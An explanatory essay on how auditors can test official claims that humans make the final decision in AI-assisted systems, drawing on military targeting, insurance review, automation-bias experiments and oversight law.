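# Auditing claims of human oversight when operators contradict the official account

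## What it means to say that a human makes the decision

Human oversight of an automated system is a person's ability to understand, question and stop or change what the system proposes or does. Armed forces, insurers, social media companies and public agencies commonly say they keep such oversight because the software recommends and a human makes the final decision. Some reviewers describe the job differently. The Israeli military says its analysts independently examine each target recommended by Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with Lavender told +972 Magazine that the army had treated its output "as if it were a human decision", and one likened the human check to a rubber stamp.

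Auditors of human oversight try to establish whether the official account or the operators' account is true. They have to define terms first, because the two sides often use the same words for different things.

### From recommendation to action

In an invented but typical case, a hospital asks a health insurer to pay for twenty more days of nursing care. The insurer's software compares the request with past cases and recommends fourteen. A nurse who works for the insurer opens the recommendation from a queue. The screen shows the recommended figure, a link to the medical record and two buttons, Confirm and Change. If the nurse presses Confirm, the insurer sends a letter refusing the last six days. Pressing Change opens a form for a written justification. The nurse presses Confirm, and the computer stores the nurse's name, the time and the words "reviewed by a clinician".

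Software of this kind is a decision-support system, which recommends or ranks options and leaves the formal decision to a person. The nurse is the operator, which here means anyone who works with the system and reviews or acts on its output. The US military uses the word more narrowly, for a person who operates a platform or weapon. The stored line is an attestation, a recorded statement that a person reviewed the case. The official account is what the insurer tells the public about the nurses' work.

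*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional story by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, describes a military version with more steps. Software gives a thirty-year-old man called Christo a score of seven out of ten for the likelihood that he belongs to the enemy force, and seven is the threshold for treating him as a member. An analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the score. The evidence includes machine-translated social media posts, a list of phone contacts and camera sightings near a base. The analyst reviews only part of it and confirms. The system then generates an intelligence report, and the command signs off quickly and sends a surveillance drone. By that point the officer in command is reading a machine's score as an analyst's finding. Airwars wrote the story to warn against the technology, so it isn't evidence of how often such things happen, but it does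 show how people later in the process can treat a hurried confirmation as established fact.

### In the loop and on the loop

Officials and scholars usually describe the reviewer's place in relation to a "loop", which generally means a decision-making process (DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*). With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person acts, so the insurer's letter is not sent until the nurse presses a button. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene.

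The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US directive on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that a supervisor can override. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with autonomous weapons that an operator supervises.

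A decision-support system for targeting differs from both kinds of weapon. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that an autonomous weapon executes a targeting decision, while a decision-support system informs one that a person makes. If the software mistakes a civilian for a fighter, harm follows only when someone believes the output and acts on it. The safeguard therefore depends entirely on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

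The categories are not firm, because they depend on how people use a machine as well as on how engineers built it. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the US Patriot missile system, which has a manual mode, in which the operator launches the attack on a detected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does. Just Security reports that the arms company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", although according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must still make the final call on each target. A label in a brochure or a policy is therefore weak evidence of daily practice. If reviewers approve everything a decision-support system recommends, the outcomes are the same as those of an autonomous system, except for a delay of a few seconds.

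Official accounts still describe a human as being in the loop. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement that cites the directive on autonomy in weapons and says a person has "always been in the loop" wherever the department relies on autonomous functions. The directive does not require this. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in department policy. After the revision, Michael Horowitz, formerly the Pentagon official in charge of the directive, complained that officials and commentators keep citing a rule that does not exist (Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...",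 a standard that, as Just Security notes, has no agreed definition. In mid-2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

The Pentagon's statement may still be true as a description of practice, and people may well approve every strike. But confirming this requires evidence other than the directive. The directive also concerns weapon systems, so it fits awkwardly with software that proposes targets long before anyone aims a weapon.

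*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the metaphor of a "human in the loop" to two different ideas. In engineering, a control loop runs from sensors to a controller and back to the machinery, and a person in it gives instructions. In an office, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means sending them information, usually without expecting them to act on it. An institution that says it has a human in the loop may mean either, but listeners will tend to assume the engineering sense.

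### Approval and influence

Suppose two nurses at the invented insurer each confirm a recommendation of fourteen days. One opened the medical record, saw that the patient already walks unaided, and concluded that fourteen days are enough. The other read only the patient's name and pressed the button. The computer stores the same line for both. The insurer can truthfully say that a clinician reviewed each case and made each decision, even though the second nurse can just as truthfully call the review a formality.

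Both statements are true because one is about formal approval and the other is about real influence. Formal approval is an act that the rules require before an outcome takes effect. A reviewer has real influence when the outcome depends on what they find. If the records had described patients who could not stand, the careful nurse would have pressed Change, and the hasty one would have pressed Confirm again. Nominal oversight, or rubber-stamping, is review in which a person formally approves a machine's output but almost never affects the outcome.

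The difference lies in what a reviewer would have done with a bad recommendation, so a single approval cannot reveal it. As a rule of thumb for claims about a human in the loop, Wilson and colleagues propose asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. Where the person has no evident effect, they call the claim "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. The rule works better over many cases than over a few. Suppose the insurer's software makes 1,000 recommendations and 30 are wrong. A careful nurse who catches 24 of them and leaves the correct ones alone still approves 97.6 per cent of the recommendations. If only three are wrong, even a perfect reviewer approves 99.7 per cent, almost the same rate as someone who approves everything without reading the file.

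Even an attentive operator may have little influence on the decision. The legal scholar Rosa Villar distinguishes authorising a target from judging it (Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*). The law of armed conflict requires attackers to assess the particular circumstances, such as whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting at that moment. Villar argues that a system that hands over a finished target profile has removed the context needed for that judgement, so the operator's approval is only "nominal input". Villar makes an exception for systems that merely display the information they have gathered, because the operator can still do the legal reasoning. The argument therefore covers only systems that deliver finished profiles, and someone still has to find out what a given army's screens show. In the Airwars story, the evidence was on the screen, but the analyst ran out of time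 to read it.

Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, judge that oversight of military AI in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran meets the human-in-the-loop requirement in name, but that incentives, political pressure, opaque systems and automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence that should prompt a check) undermine it. They may be right, but a judgment about three wars does not replace evidence about a particular unit or system.

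Institutions have reasons to let a person's formal role in a decision pass for real control over it. Wilson and colleagues point to European data protection law, where certain rights attach only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so a company can argue that those rights do not apply when a person is involved in the process. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) cautions that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not become a way to deflect accountability for what the system decides.

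### The stages of military targeting

The insurance example has one reviewer and one button. A military strike involves several people, so "a human makes the decision" can refer to any of them. Armies divide the process differently, but six stages are enough to follow the military cases. These stages are a simplified version of the scheme in the Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US manual on joint targeting.

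1. Nomination: analysts or a subordinate command propose a person, building or object as a target.
2. Vetting: intelligence agencies check the evidence. In US practice it sits in an electronic target folder, which has to show, in an example from Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, that a building is an insurgent weapons cache and not a general store.
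3. Legal check: a military lawyer advises the commander on the law of war and the rules of engagement. The lawyer's role is advisory.
4. Approval: the commander, or someone to whom the commander has delegated the task, approves the list of targets in order of priority.
5. Strike: a unit plans and carries out the attack.
6. Damage assessment: staff work out what the attack did.

For planned targets, the early stages can take place well before the strike. The US manual also covers dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. The same questions must then be answered much faster. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, describes a commander with ninety seconds to act on an AI recommendation. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics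 warn*, reported that witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI leaves less time to intervene. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relied on Bloomberg's account of internal documents to report that the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 that gives AI a larger role in designating targets.

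Decision-support systems can be used at almost any of these stages. Blanchard and Bruun cite reports that armed forces already use them to nominate and rank targets, and add that a ranking shapes which potential targets the user sees. An officer at the approval stage may therefore be able to reject a bad entry on the list but have no way to notice what the software left off.

Both sides of a dispute can also be truthful if they are describing different stages. An official who says that a human makes the final decision is usually talking about approval. An intelligence officer who talks about clicking through names in seconds is usually talking about nomination or vetting. This leaves open whether anyone at a later stage looked at the evidence again, or whether the lawyer and the commander each assumed that somebody earlier had done so.

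### What an outsider can and cannot see

An auditor judges the official account by comparing it with evidence of what reviewers actually did. A regulator or a military inspector general may be able to demand the logs, question current reviewers, watch them work, and slip test cases into the queue. Journalists, academics, human rights researchers and lawyers for affected families normally have none of these powers, so they work from public statements, former employees, published totals, court filings, leaks and the visible results of decisions.

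An inspector can draw a random sample of cases, but an outsider has to rely on evidence that people with an interest in the answer have usually selected. The institution releases figures that suit it. Former employees who talk to reporters are more likely than their colleagues to have been unhappy with the work, and they may have seen only one team in one busy month. As a result, an outsider can often show only that the official account cannot be true as it stands, or that it is compatible with the known facts, but not exactly how good the review was.

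An auditor can get the verdict wrong by accepting a formality as oversight. At the invented insurer, an auditor who watches the appeals team spend half an hour on each file and sees a signature on every record may report that clinicians review all refusals, although the nurses on the main queue never open the medical record. Patients then go without a protection that everyone believes they have, and the insurer gains a defence against complaints.

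An auditor can also dismiss real oversight by relying on an unrepresentative witness. Suppose the insurer employs forty nurses. Six work at night under a quota and approve cases in ten seconds, while the other thirty-four read the files and regularly overrule the software. A former night nurse describes the job accurately, and the auditor wrongly concludes that review is a sham across the company, when most patients' cases are properly reviewed. Managers who get no credit for a working check then have less reason to keep paying for it.

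An auditor who demands documentary proof before doubting an institution will seldom wrong an honest one, but will clear many that keep their records private. Believing every insider would catch more shams, but would also condemn some careful reviewers. How much proof to require depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do, and a wrong verdict does far less harm when the review concerns deleted posts than when it concerns air strikes.

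## Why reviewers approve what a machine proposes

Automation bias, or undue reliance on a machine's output, takes two forms. A person makes what psychologists call an error of commission by acting on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, and an error of omission by overlooking a problem because the machine did not flag it. The invented insurer's hasty nurse, who would confirm fourteen days even for a patient unable to stand, would make an error of commission. If the insurer's software is also supposed to flag patients whose condition has worsened, a nurse who passes over one because no flag appeared makes an error of omission.

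An auditor can look for errors of commission by comparing approvals with the case files. Errors of omission are harder to find because nobody may have opened the case.

### The flight-simulator experiments

Much of the early research concerned cockpits, which the aviation industry was automating in the hope of reducing human error. The founding experiment, which the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier published with Mark Burdick of NASA in 1999, tested 80 students on a basic flight simulator. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Each student completed eight flights, each lasting a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events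 and gave instructions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Across 100 events, the automated aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65 per cent), and almost a quarter followed all six. The students guessed that the aid's instructions were right 82 per cent of the time, when the actual figure was 94 per cent, so great faith in the aid does not explain why they followed its wrong instructions.

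Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. An institution can therefore be right that its staff do better with the software, even if they catch few of the software's mistakes.

In a further experiment, Skitka tested several safeguards on 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. A second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no reliable effect. Students who were taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Official accounts often cite a second signature and a written duty to verify as safeguards, so these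 results are a reason to ask for evidence that such safeguards work.

Skitka also asked whether people check the other evidence and discount it, or never check it. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer and gauges disagreed over which engine had failed, and learned how reliable each source was. On average they showed no preference for the computer and mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka inferred that people who follow wrong instructions have usually not looked at the other evidence. This support is indirect, because answering a written question is much easier than flying a busy simulator. But if the inference is right, showing reviewers the contrary evidence should help more than urging them to be sceptical.

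Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Almost all of them shut down the engine based on the message. In a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. An auditor who had only interviewed them would have recorded a checking procedure that they honestly described but did not follow.

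### Newer experiments with AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) later tested AI advice on a much larger group of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion, sometimes a wrong one, from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

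Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's knowledge of AI increased. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score. They estimated that the chance of a person changing their answer after an AI suggestion was 20 per cent at the lowest score, peaked at 25 per cent at middling scores and fell to 16 per cent at the highest. Their explanation is that beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge are overconfident about it, and people with more knowledge have learned its limits.

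The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it may appear, because it combines right and wrong suggestions, and changing an answer is a mistake only if the suggestion is wrong. Very few participants knew much about AI, as only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Still, the result is a reason not to accept a short introductory course as proof that reviewers will be careful.

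Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same task in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, while this description made little difference to the comparison group.

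Military education may explain the difference, but the study cannot establish that. The cadets were volunteers, and the comparison group answered three years earlier, when people had less experience with AI. The experiment also covers only errors of commission, because participants never had to notice something the AI failed to mention.

Both surveys made participants commit to an answer before seeing any advice, which probably lowered their reliance on it. In Skitka's simulator and at the invented insurer, the machine's recommendation came first. The low error rate among cadets may therefore be due as much to the order of events on the screen as to the cadets themselves.

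In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave specialists in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for the kinds of answer that the AI graded badly, or concentrated on borderline cases. These were design workshops with four small groups, so they do not measure the share of wrong grades that reviewers catch. But they suggest that motivated experts who are short of time need a way to decide which cases to skip.

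### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot air defence batteries misidentified and shot down a British and an American fighter aircraft. Three aircrew died, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Patriot tracks and identifies aircraft and missiles automatically while its crew supervises. Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, so two of eleven engagements (18 per cent) hit allies, a rate that a U.S. Army Research Laboratory report called unacceptable.

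Some of the Army's own experts blamed the way crews used the automation. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that General Michael Vane worried about crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience with the Patriot, later wrote about the shootdowns in CNAS's *Patriot Wars*. Breaking Defense quotes his conclusion that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

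Other investigators put more weight on training, equipment or software. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained for twelve years mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that the system had too much autonomy. SpaceNews reported that the board also criticised the poor performance of the systems for identifying friendly forces and crews' inability to combine the Patriot's radar picture with data from other sensors. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the malfunction to a disconnect between the Army and its software contractors during development, and argues that a better organisational culture in the Army would not have prevented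 it.

These explanations overlap, but they differ on what the crews could have known. Automation bias requires that other evidence was available, as when a crew ignores a second sensor showing a friendly aircraft. If the only display in front of the crew showed an incoming missile, they had nothing to check it against, and a more vigilant crew might also have fired. Before attributing the error to misplaced trust, an auditor has to reconstruct what was on the screen and what else the crew could have consulted in time.

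### Laws that rely on the reviewer

Governments have written human review into many of their rules on algorithms. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, or give people extra rights in such cases. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

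Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. An operator may be able to avoid a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer, a loophole that Wilson and colleagues noted in European data protection law. Giving reviewers discretion does not solve the problem either, because people are poor at judging which outputs are wrong. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in the United States often depart from risk scores, but typically to detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Several policies recommend explaining the algorithm's reasoning to reviewers, but in some experiments explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations.

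The task is difficult partly because agencies adopt an algorithm expecting it to predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Green argues that such oversight policies do harm because they reassure the public about faulty systems and shift blame to front-line employees. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigation rather than the technology.

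Green's evidence shows that neither a rule requiring review nor frequent overrides establish that review works, but it doesn't show that every form of review must fail. Green mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and leaves open how far oversight can improve. Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to publish evidence that its planned form of oversight works and win public approval, which would help auditors in any case.

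### Rival explanations for quick approval

A reviewer may approve a case in seconds for reasons that have little to do with automation bias. Alberdi (2009) warns that the label "over-reliance" can mislead institutions into responding with training or new procedures that leave other causes untouched. The Israeli officers who described approving Lavender's output in seconds, for example, could have been under orders, short of time or convinced that the system was accurate.

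The table lists what an auditor would expect to find under each explanation. These signs are inferred from how each cause would operate and have not been validated as a diagnostic test.

| Explanation | What an auditor would expect to see | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Reviewers have time, evidence and authority, but seldom open the evidence. They catch more errors when they judge a case before seeing the recommendation. | Ask for the reviewer's own judgment first; teach reviewers about both kinds of error. |
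| Quotas | Review times cluster around the pace that the target demands. Managers warn slow reviewers. Reviews lengthen when managers suspend the target. | Drop the target, or reward errors caught as well as cases closed. |
| Workload | The same reviewers check carefully on quiet days and hurry when the queue grows or other duties compete. | Hire more reviewers, or send them fewer cases. |
| Orders | Messages or briefings tell staff to accept the output. Approvals jump across a whole team on one date. Superiors reverse refusals. | Withdraw the order, and hold whoever gave it responsible. |
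| Missing information | The screen shows a score without the evidence behind it. Reviewers miss errors even when they take their time, but catch them when they have the full file. | Put the evidence on the screen. |
| Fear of blame | Refusing a recommendation takes a written justification or a superior's consent, and approving takes neither. Managers punish wrong refusals and excuse wrong approvals. | Require equal paperwork for both choices; protect reviewers who refuse in good faith. |
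| Reasonable trust | Independent experts who recheck approved cases find few errors. Reviewers slow down for unusual cases and catch the errors there. | Keep quick review for routine cases, and go on rechecking a sample. |

Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures require military personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote them. Training the operators would then achieve little, because they are doing as they were told. An auditor who blames a psychological bias would also let the responsible officers escape scrutiny.

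In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a study of AI systems that write software, Jarmak (2026) notes that a reviewer may appear ineffective because the interface concealed the evidence needed for a judgment. A log shows the same short review time whether the reviewer ignored the evidence or had none to read. To tell the two apart, an auditor needs to see the screen as the reviewer saw it, or get a detailed description from someone who used it.

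Fear of blame is hard to document because people seldom write down that they were afraid. The EDPS observes that operators may hesitate to override a system in case its recommendation later proves correct. The screen's design can be a clue. The invented insurer's nurses must give written reasons for changing a recommendation, but not for confirming one. This makes every refusal slower and easier to trace to a particular nurse, though the insurer may have added the form for a good reason, since some agencies require written reasons to discourage careless overrides.

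Workload and automation bias often occur together. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that people monitor automation less well when several tasks compete for their attention. If reviewers catch more errors once they have fewer cases, workload was at least part of the cause. Reducing the workload further is unlikely to help if reviewers already have plenty of time and still do not open the files.

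The institution's best defence is often that the tool is accurate and its reviewers know it. Suppose the insurer's software is wrong once in 1,000 cases, and a careful check takes ten minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors. The nurses then spend an average of about 208 hours for each error they catch. An insurer might reasonably decide that a quick look is enough for most cases and that the nurses' time is better used elsewhere. For air strikes, 208 hours of staff time would be well worth spending to prevent an attack on the wrong building.

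This defence depends on a measured error rate for the cases in question. An average can hide a group of patients for whom the software does badly, and reviewers may never learn how their past decisions turned out. Accuracy also makes reviewers check less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A reviewer may start with well-founded trust, gradually stop checking, and then miss new errors when the software changes or is used on unfamiliar cases.

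### Distrust of good advice

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, when they reject an algorithm in favour of their own judgment despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups in their study rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 45.1 per cent, so whatever protected the cadets against bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

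The figures probably overstate the aversion. The paper describes the trials as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but its count of 516 cadet trials is close to the total for all the easier trials with AI advice. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI, which gives roughly 524. The count therefore seems to include trials in which correct advice agreed with a correct first answer, leaving nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

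Their military example is the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. *Machine Failing* includes the same incident among its cases of accidents in which software development decisions played a central part. As with the Patriot, the human error is clear enough, but its cause is disputed.

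Trust can also change over the life of a system. Horowitz (2026) describes early overconfidence, when users see a new technology as a complete solution, and later "trust gaps". Horowitz and Kahn explain a trust gap as a period when users who were disappointed by a system still distrust it after it has improved. A team that rejects many recommendations may therefore be careful, or may be discarding good advice because of faults the system no longer has. To find out which, an auditor has to check whether the rejected recommendations were wrong.

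Some measures reduce overreliance. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies, and Kahn and colleagues conclude from it that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. The students in Skitka's study followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about automation bias, though they still followed more than two in six. An official account that mentions training is therefore more convincing if the institution can say what the training covered and how many errors reviewers caught before and after it.

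### From the laboratory to the job

Experienced people make these errors too. The pilots in the engine-fire test were professionals, and the 2010 review found complacency in both experts and novices, which simple practice did not eliminate. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience.

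The error rates, however, depend heavily on the set-up. Skitka's aid failed on 12 of 100 events, and many working systems fail less often, which gives reviewers less reason to stay alert. Her students also had gauges they knew were always right. An intelligence analyst may have only an old photograph and a disputed phone record to compare with the software's output, so checking takes longer and may not settle the question. But nobody's life depended on what the students did, and a real reviewer who understands the stakes may take more care.

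Experiments also leave out many of the conditions reviewers work under. The survey participants had no commander, no quota and no colleagues waiting for the next target. Kahn and colleagues mention reports that the US military used the Maven Smart System, its main AI targeting software, to help attack thousands of targets in Iran in a short period. A twelve-minute survey cannot reproduce that pressure. These differences could push the error rate in either direction, so nobody can apply the 65 per cent from Skitka's simulator or the 8 per cent from West Point to an insurer or a targeting cell.

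The experiments are most useful as evidence against the argument that review must be real because the reviewers are trained, well informed and free to refuse. Skitka's students had accurate gauges, had been warned about the aid and were free to ignore it, yet most still followed its wrong instructions. Finding out how often a particular insurer's nurses catch bad recommendations requires testing those nurses at their normal pace, for instance by planting errors in their usual queue.

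## Turning an official statement into claims that can be tested

An audit starts with the exact words of the official account, who said them, when, and about which system. The auditor then splits the statement into separate claims, each specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. Suppose the invented insurer says that "a qualified clinician reviews every refusal". Patients learn from this that the reviewers have some qualification and that they review every refusal, but not whether the review happens before the letter goes out, what the clinician reads, or whether a clinician has ever changed a result.

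### Six conditions of real review

According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a reviewer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that suit the role. The EDPS takes these four conditions from Sterz and colleagues, and adds that organisations should give reviewers enough time and training. Outsiders can rarely observe intentions, so an auditor is better off looking at results. That gives six conditions of real review: presence before the decision takes effect, authority to refuse, information, time, competence and a demonstrable effect on outcomes.

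The EDPS describes several systems in which human reviewers had a formal role but often lacked the practical authority, training or incentives to carry it out. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from above. In the Basque Country, police officers and judges received risk scores for partner violence and often lacked the training to interpret them. Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated welfare debt notices from 2016 to 2019, could in theory override the notices, but their performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy, and many processed notices without proper review.

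The table turns each condition into a claim and lists evidence on both sides.

| Condition | Claim to test | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | A person reviews each case before the decision takes effect. | Reliable timestamps that put a review before every letter, deletion or strike. | Decisions that took effect with no reviewer on duty; approvals that staff entered afterwards. |
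| Authority | The reviewer can refuse a recommendation without being punished for it. | Written powers, together with actual refusals that stood. | Orders to accept the output; superiors who routinely reverse refusals. |
| Information | The reviewer can see the evidence behind the recommendation. | A demonstration of the reviewer's screen; records of reviewers opening the files. | A screen that shows only a name or score; source files that reviewers had no access to. |
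| Time | The reviewer has long enough to make the checks the case needs. | Staffing and caseload figures that leave room for those checks; observation at the normal pace. | More cases than the staff on duty could have checked; quotas that make checking impossible. |
| Competence | The reviewer understands the subject and the system's typical errors. | Job requirements, the content of training, and test results. | Reviewers who cannot explain what a score means; no training on the system's faults. |
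| Effect | Reviewers stop wrong recommendations. | Tests or rechecked samples in which reviewers caught a large share of the errors. | Reviewers who approve wrong recommendations about as often as right ones. |

An institution that fails any one condition does not have real review, at least for the cases affected. Showing that its review is real requires evidence on all six conditions, although direct evidence of effect can replace much of the other evidence. If reviewers demonstrably catch most errors, they must have had enough time and information to do so. Good working conditions are weaker evidence of real review, as Skitka's simulator experiment showed.

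To test whether oversight has an effect, the auditor has to ask which recommendations reviewers stop, as well as how many. The EDPS reports experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more inclined to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first. Reviewers like these might change many outcomes without correcting the system's errors.

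How long a reviewer needs also depends on the question. In the EDPS's example, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. Before deciding how many minutes are enough, an auditor should therefore list the checks a competent reviewer would make. Writing down in advance what evidence would refute the claim similarly stops the auditor from moving the threshold after seeing the answers.

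### Admiral Cooper's statement about Iran

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, led the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM Commander Provides Update on Operation Epic Fury* (2026), a video dated 11 March, he praised the "advanced AI tools" that American forces were using. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he said, "and what not to shoot, and when to shoot." By then US forces had struck more than 5,500 targets. DefenseScoop pointed out in *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* that Cooper did not name any AI system.

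Cooper clearly asserted human presence. "Always" allows no exceptions, so a single strike that no person had approved would refute the claim. But "will" makes the sentence partly a promise, so an auditor should ask Central Command whether it also describes the 5,500 targets already struck. At a Pentagon briefing on 16 April, Cooper used the present tense: "Humans are always in the loop in this process" (New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026)). That version is weaker in another way, because a person can be in the loop without deciding anything.

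The words "what not to shoot" also imply authority to refuse. Cooper did not say who has it, and "humans" could mean the commander, a junior analyst or both. It is also unclear what counts as one decision. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and Just Security observes that the Pentagon has not specified how tightly bounded a group must be. If the tanks scatter before a drone swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the original decision covers each vehicle, but someone who approved the formation twenty minutes earlier could still say that a human had decided what to shoot.

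On what information decision-makers receive, Cooper said only that AI helps staff sift vast amounts of data so that leaders can "cut through the noise". This describes how material reaches decision-makers, but not whether they can see the underlying evidence or would notice if the software had filtered something out.

Cooper did not say how long anyone spends on a target, but did say that AI can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. People may have more time for judgment than they used to if only the sifting has become faster, but they have less if the time for checking has also been cut. In a sworn declaration quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the military used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. This averages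 about one target every three minutes, but that is not the review time per target, because many people work in parallel. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes a process in which intelligence staff first compile a database of thousands of possible targets, which weapons specialists, lawyers and planners then work through.

Cooper said nothing about competence or effect. The video contains no description of the reviewers' training and no count of the recommendations they rejected.

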